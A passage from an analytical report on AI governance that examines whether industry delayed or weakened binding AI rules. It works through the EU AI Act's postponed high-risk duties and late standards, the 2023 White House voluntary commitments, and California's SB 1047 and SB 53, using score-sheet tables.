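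Of the two delays the companies requested, they got the one where standards were missing but not the one where a code of practice had just come out. This suggests that the missing standards mattered, but timing could also explain the difference, because the duties for general-purpose models were due to start a month after the letter and the EU could not have changed the law that quickly.

### Would the rules have moved anyway?

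Several parts of the Act took effect without any harmonised standard. The bans have applied since February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, though by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those models. So a missing standard does not force lawmakers to postpone a rule. The high-risk rules were harder to start without one, because they cover a far larger and more varied set of companies, many of them small, and because most providers will have to assess their own compliance.

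The delay also covers rules that the requested standards do not. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on the requirements for high-risk systems, the provider's quality management and the assessment before sale. The Omnibus postponed those rules together with the duties of organisations that use the systems. For example, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, which requires no engineering standard, and some public bodies and companies must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. Some of these duties do depend on the provider, such as following instructions that the provider must write first. But lawmakers could have kept the original date for some duties, and late standards do not explain why they didn't.

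The other official reason for the delay concerned the national authorities that enforce the high-risk rules. Finished standards would not help much in a country that had not appointed one. Lawmakers might have delayed the rules for that reason alone, although it is easier for an authority to start work after a law applies than for a company to comply before it knows how.

Late standards probably made the delay longer and easier to pass. Without them, the companies' case would have rested on the fact that officials had not been appointed and on general complaints about cost, and the Commission had resisted those complaints in July.

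### The specifications the Commission did not write

The Commission could instead have written common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. Article 41 of the Act allows this if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no listed standard is likely within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines by September 2025.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but was not planning common specifications. It valued standards as a record of the state of the art and of agreement between industry and society. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

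There are practical arguments against the Commission writing its own specifications. It had assigned about a dozen officials to review the drafts, and writing ten sets of technical requirements would have taken far more. A rival text might have led experts to abandon JTC 21. It would also have needed its own consultation, in which the same companies would have taken part. But Yeung and Shaw's case for common specifications on politically contested products is strongest for AI, because elected lawmakers or accountable officials can reasonably be expected to answer questions about bias and acceptable risk.

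The Commission's choice not to write common specifications weakens the official account of the delay. In recital 40, lawmakers listed late common specifications among their reasons for postponing the rules. But five months before the Omnibus became law, and after proposing the postponement, the Commission had said that it did not plan to write any. Some of the lateness was therefore the Commission's own decision, and companies on a standards committee cannot be blamed for that part.

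### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants declare their clients, make the minutes public and ensure a better balance of interests. The rules for the Commission's own expert groups have similar requirements.

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission answered that a standard has legal effect only once it is listed, so the judgments do not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said that applying the expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive the committee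 of expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to banning experts with a conflict of interest, but it does not address the request to know who they are.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

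The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She also stressed that transparency is important when drawing up measures that will be key to carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

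Anjinho examined how the Commission supervised the process, not why the drafts were late, so neither companies nor their critics can cite her work as a finding on the companies' conduct. Her suggestions may have more effect through legislation. In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs its relations with the standards bodies, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing. If Parliament and the Council add a duty to publish affiliations and minutes, researchers will be able to test future claims of deliberate delay against those records.

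### The score sheet for the standards

The claim that standards work weakened the Act needs its own column, because a committee can deliver a standard late without making it lax.

| Test | The standards work delayed the high-risk rules | The standards work weakened them |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | For: the rules were already law, with a starting date | For: the same |
| Control | Partly: companies are strongly represented, but national bodies vote, and the Commission could have written its own text | Partly: the same, and the Commission can refuse to list a standard |
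| Use | For: lawmakers gave late standards as a reason in recitals 2 and 40 | Against: the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it did not match the Act |
| Change | For: sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I | Unknown: only one standard had appeared by October 2026 |
| Alternatives | Partly: late authorities and company lobbying also pushed for a delay, and other parts of the Act started without standards | Unknown: there are too few finished standards to compare |

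## Voluntary commitments and AI law in the United States

The EU postponed duties that its lawmakers had already passed. The United States had no general AI law to postpone when seven companies made a set of promises to the White House in July 2023. Lobbyists later used those promises, and the federal government's work on standards, to argue against a California AI bill. A year after that bill failed, California turned some of the companies' own practices into legal duties.

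### Eight promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the text of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders red-team major new models for risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks
2. share information about dangers with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
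4. reward people who report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-made sound and images
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do
7. give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The commitments included no penalties and gave nobody the job of checking compliance. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. A company could therefore release a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without having to produce a safety report. For the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own best model.

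The Biden administration called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that made developers of the riskiest models tell the government when they were training one and share their safety test results. Part of the second promise thus became compulsory within about three months. The promises remained after President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

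### The Frontier Model Forum

Under the second promise, companies also had to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, days after making the promises. Anthropic (2023) and its partners said the forum would identify best practices, support safety research and share information with governments and others. Only organisations that develop and deploy the most capable models could join. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

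Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, an article for Fortune, called the Frontier Model Forum "what may be the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says in *Our mission* that it "does not engage in lobbying". It chose this restriction itself, since its legal form, the one American trade associations use, would allow lobbying. The members give up little, because each of them can lobby separately. Their representatives make up the Forum's operating board and their fees fund it, so the Forum easily passes the control test.

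### What a check of the promises found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight promises, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average across all 16 was 53 per cent. The six members of the Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent.

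The average scores for individual promises need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made sound and images, but many got full marks because they made no such models. They averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero, though some may have had good security and not disclosed it, since the details can help someone steal the weights. The 34 per cent average for rewarding people who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

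A company could score highly without having changed anything because of its promises. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, which they might have done anyway because it is good advertising. The researchers recommended that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show what the commitments had led them to change. OpenAI later wrote that the commitments "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that the company had not changed much.

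### Who cited the promises against SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether such promises could help stop a law. The bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm, such as through a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure, take precautions, and be able to shut the model down.

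Senator Wiener used voluntary measures as an argument for his bill. When he introduced it, his office said the bill would write into law the best practices of a new consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the federal standards agency NIST that wrote voluntary guidance on testing advanced models. When the bill went to the governor in August 2024, Wiener said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

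His opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same work. The most active was the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), which led a coalition including CCIA, the lobby association whose European arm later called for a pause in the AI Act. In March it told a state senate committee that it would make "far more sense" to let the AI Safety Institute finish its work first. In August the coalition began its case against the bill, in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), with the need for a national approach, and said this was why many of its members had signed the White House commitments. CalChamber repeated the argument in September when it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

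OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, and listed the commitments among existing federal efforts. The letter wrongly described them as part of Biden's executive order, which came later. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), and the Consumer Technology Association pointed to leading companies' work with the AI Safety Institute. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) cited the executive order and NIST's coming guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the speaker of the State Assembly that the technical standards the bill needed were still underdeveloped.

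| Letter, 2024 | Companies' promises | Federal work on standards |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, 26 March | The bill goes further than any of them | Let the institute finish first |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Not mentioned | Standards are "significantly underdeveloped" |
| OpenAI, 21 August | Cited as federal progress | Federal agencies have the expertise |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Not mentioned | The bill would "duplicate the federal efforts" |
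| CalChamber, floor alert, August | Cited as the members' contribution | The institute published draft guidance in July |
| SIIA, 30 August | Not mentioned | Companies already work with the institute |
| CalChamber, 6 September | Cited, with members' support | A California bill "next year" could build on it |

Industry did cite voluntary commitments as a reason for less law. But every letter in the table mentions the federal standards work, which the government ran, and none mentions the Frontier Model Forum.

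Companies also won changes to the bill by asking for them directly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, a committee passed it on 15 August with significant amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others. By the end of the month, for example, the bill no longer exposed developers to perjury charges.

### The governor's reasons

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by cost and computing power (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He did not mention the companies' voluntary commitments.

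Newsom wrote in his veto message that any California AI law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he gave the AI Safety Institute's unfinished guidance as an example of the right kind of work. He was using unfinished voluntary standards to explain why he was stopping a law, which is close to what CalChamber had asked for in March. But he also rejected the claim that California should leave the subject to Washington, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

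Newsom might well have vetoed the bill even if the institute had not existed. His objection to the size threshold did not depend on anybody's standards, and he had already warned against over-regulation at an event in Berkeley that year. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, had called it "ill-informed".

### "Anti-regulatory AI"

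One of the cases in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) is the argument that the science is too young for a law. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 when he wrote about file-sharing software. Some technologies help a company avoid an existing law. For instance, a company may train on synthetic (computer-generated) data and argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no real person. Other technologies help change a coming law by making voluntary safeguards look sufficient.

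Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in the second group. Several developers have published frameworks in which they promise to add certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The companies present the tests as rigorous in these documents, but stress that the tests are new when a legislature proposes binding rules. Anthropic wrote about SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had used the same word to a federal agency in 2023. Governments then pay for more research on evaluations, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific and delays binding rules.

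One objection is that both statements can be true. A rough test can be good enough for a company that is willing to add protections whenever the result is unclear, but a court deciding whether to fine somebody needs a more exact one. Lofgren and Eshoo, who had no model to sell, also thought the science was immature. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, so it did not use its quoted statement to ask for a veto.

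Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. They quote companies making the argument, which shows that it was used, but they do not follow a bill to see whether legislators accepted it. The veto message comes closest to such acceptance, and there the argument came second to the complaint about size.

Another objection is that voluntary practice often comes before law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and regulators later built formal rules on them. Courts may also treat common industry practice as evidence of what a careful company should do, so a promise that many companies keep can count against a company that doesn't keep it. Wildeford also recognizes that companies can abandon voluntary commitments. In 2025, Google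 dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to do the same with safety.

### From published frameworks to legal duties

By February 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had published safety frameworks. Newsom had convened a group of experts, and their final report stressed transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a new bill, to include the report's findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

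California's *SB 53* requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

| Subject | What companies had promised or done | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading developers published one and could drop it | Write, publish and follow one |
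| New models | Promised in 2023 to publish reports | Publish a transparency report |
| Dangerous incidents | Promised to share information; only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable agreement with the federal government by the end of 2024 | Report critical incidents to the state's emergency office |
| Outside testing | Promised in 2023 | Describe any outside testing, with no duty to have it |
| Staff who raise concerns | No promise in 2023 | Protection from retaliation |
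| Broken promises | Bad publicity | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer's framework says it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Before 2026, the developer risked only embarrassment if it skipped the test for one release, but now California can fine it. However, the developer writes the framework and the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. In 2000 the FTC could punish companies in roughly the same way for breaking their privacy policies, but California also requires companies to publish their promises.

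SB 53 is a case of industry shaping the law. It requires developers to describe how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the Frontier Model Forum's publications a route into the law. Whether industry also weakened the law depends on the baseline. SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047, which both houses had passed, but Newsom had already vetoed that bill. Companies that already had a safety framework had little to lose from SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote.

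The contrast between SB 1047 and SB 53 fits the experiments by Malhotra and by Dana and Nadler, in which voluntary action reduced support for a much stricter law but could raise support for a law requiring the same action. SB 1047 would have required more than companies had promised, and their promises became an argument against it. SB 53 mostly required them to do what they said they already did. Two bills and one governor are too few to prove that the same effect was at work.

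New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, took a similar route. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. It also requires developers to publish safety plans, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. In 2026 Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office. That requirement went beyond what SB 53 had taken from the companies' frameworks and was closer to the outside testing the companies had promised in 2023.

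### The campaign for federal pre-emption

Many companies would prefer that states not write AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that part.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws. Illinois passed its AI law after the order. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but Congress can override one, a federal agency can do so within the powers Congress has given it, and a court can strike one down as unconstitutional.

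A company's promise may make legislators less keen to act, but unlike federal pre-emption, it leaves them free to change their minds. If the developer in the example above stopped testing for biological weapons, a state could respond with a new law. Under the ten-year moratorium, the state could not have enforced that law.

Opponents of SB 1047 combined the two arguments in their 2024 letters. They wanted California to leave the subject to the federal government, whose record consisted largely of voluntary commitments, unfinished guidance and an executive order. Lofgren and Eshoo recalled defending California's privacy and clean air rules against federal pre-emption, but thought the state should "defer to the federal legislative efforts" here. Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models. Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology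 regulation "since computers used floppy disks", as the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported. Trump rescinded the executive order four months after the veto, removing much of what the letters had relied on.

Voluntary commitments helped to fill the gap left by the lack of a federal AI law. If Congress barred states from regulating AI and wrote no rules of its own, only those commitments would remain. Newsom instead treated the gap as a reason for California to act. When he signed SB 53, he defended the state's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

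### A voluntary framework that may work as a licence

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order amounts to licensing. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor will find it hard to refuse the government early access to its next model.

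In this case, the "voluntary" arrangement may give the state more power than a law would, whereas critics of industry ethics bodies usually worry that voluntary commitments give it less. The arrangement still lacks the protections a statute provides the public, such as published criteria and a right of appeal, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

In 2026 three state lawmakers, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech (the author of the Illinois law), also asked leading companies for a voluntary, independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They wanted companies to act at once instead of racing on while governments caught up. All three had already passed laws, so they evidently did not expect the agreement to replace legislation.

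### The score sheet for the United States

| Test | The 2023 promises stopped a federal law | Voluntary measures stopped SB 1047 | Company frameworks weakened SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Partly: the White House wanted legislation, but Congress had no known majority | For: both houses passed the bill | Partly: a stricter bill had passed in 2024, but Newsom had vetoed it |
| Control | Partly: companies chose to sign, but the White House published the text | Partly: companies made the promises, but NIST ran the standards work | For: each company wrote its own framework |
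| Use | Against: the White House called the promises a first step towards binding rules | Partly: lobbyists cited both, and Newsom cited only the institute's unfinished guidance | Against: lawmakers made the frameworks compulsory |
| Change | Partly: Biden's order added duties, and Trump rescinded it | For: the veto killed the bill | Partly: the law asks less than SB 1047 but more than companies had to do before |
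| Alternatives | Against: Congress rarely passes technology laws, promises or not | Partly: Newsom objected to the size threshold, and members of Congress urged a veto | Partly: the expert group recommended transparency, and Newsom had already refused a stricter law |
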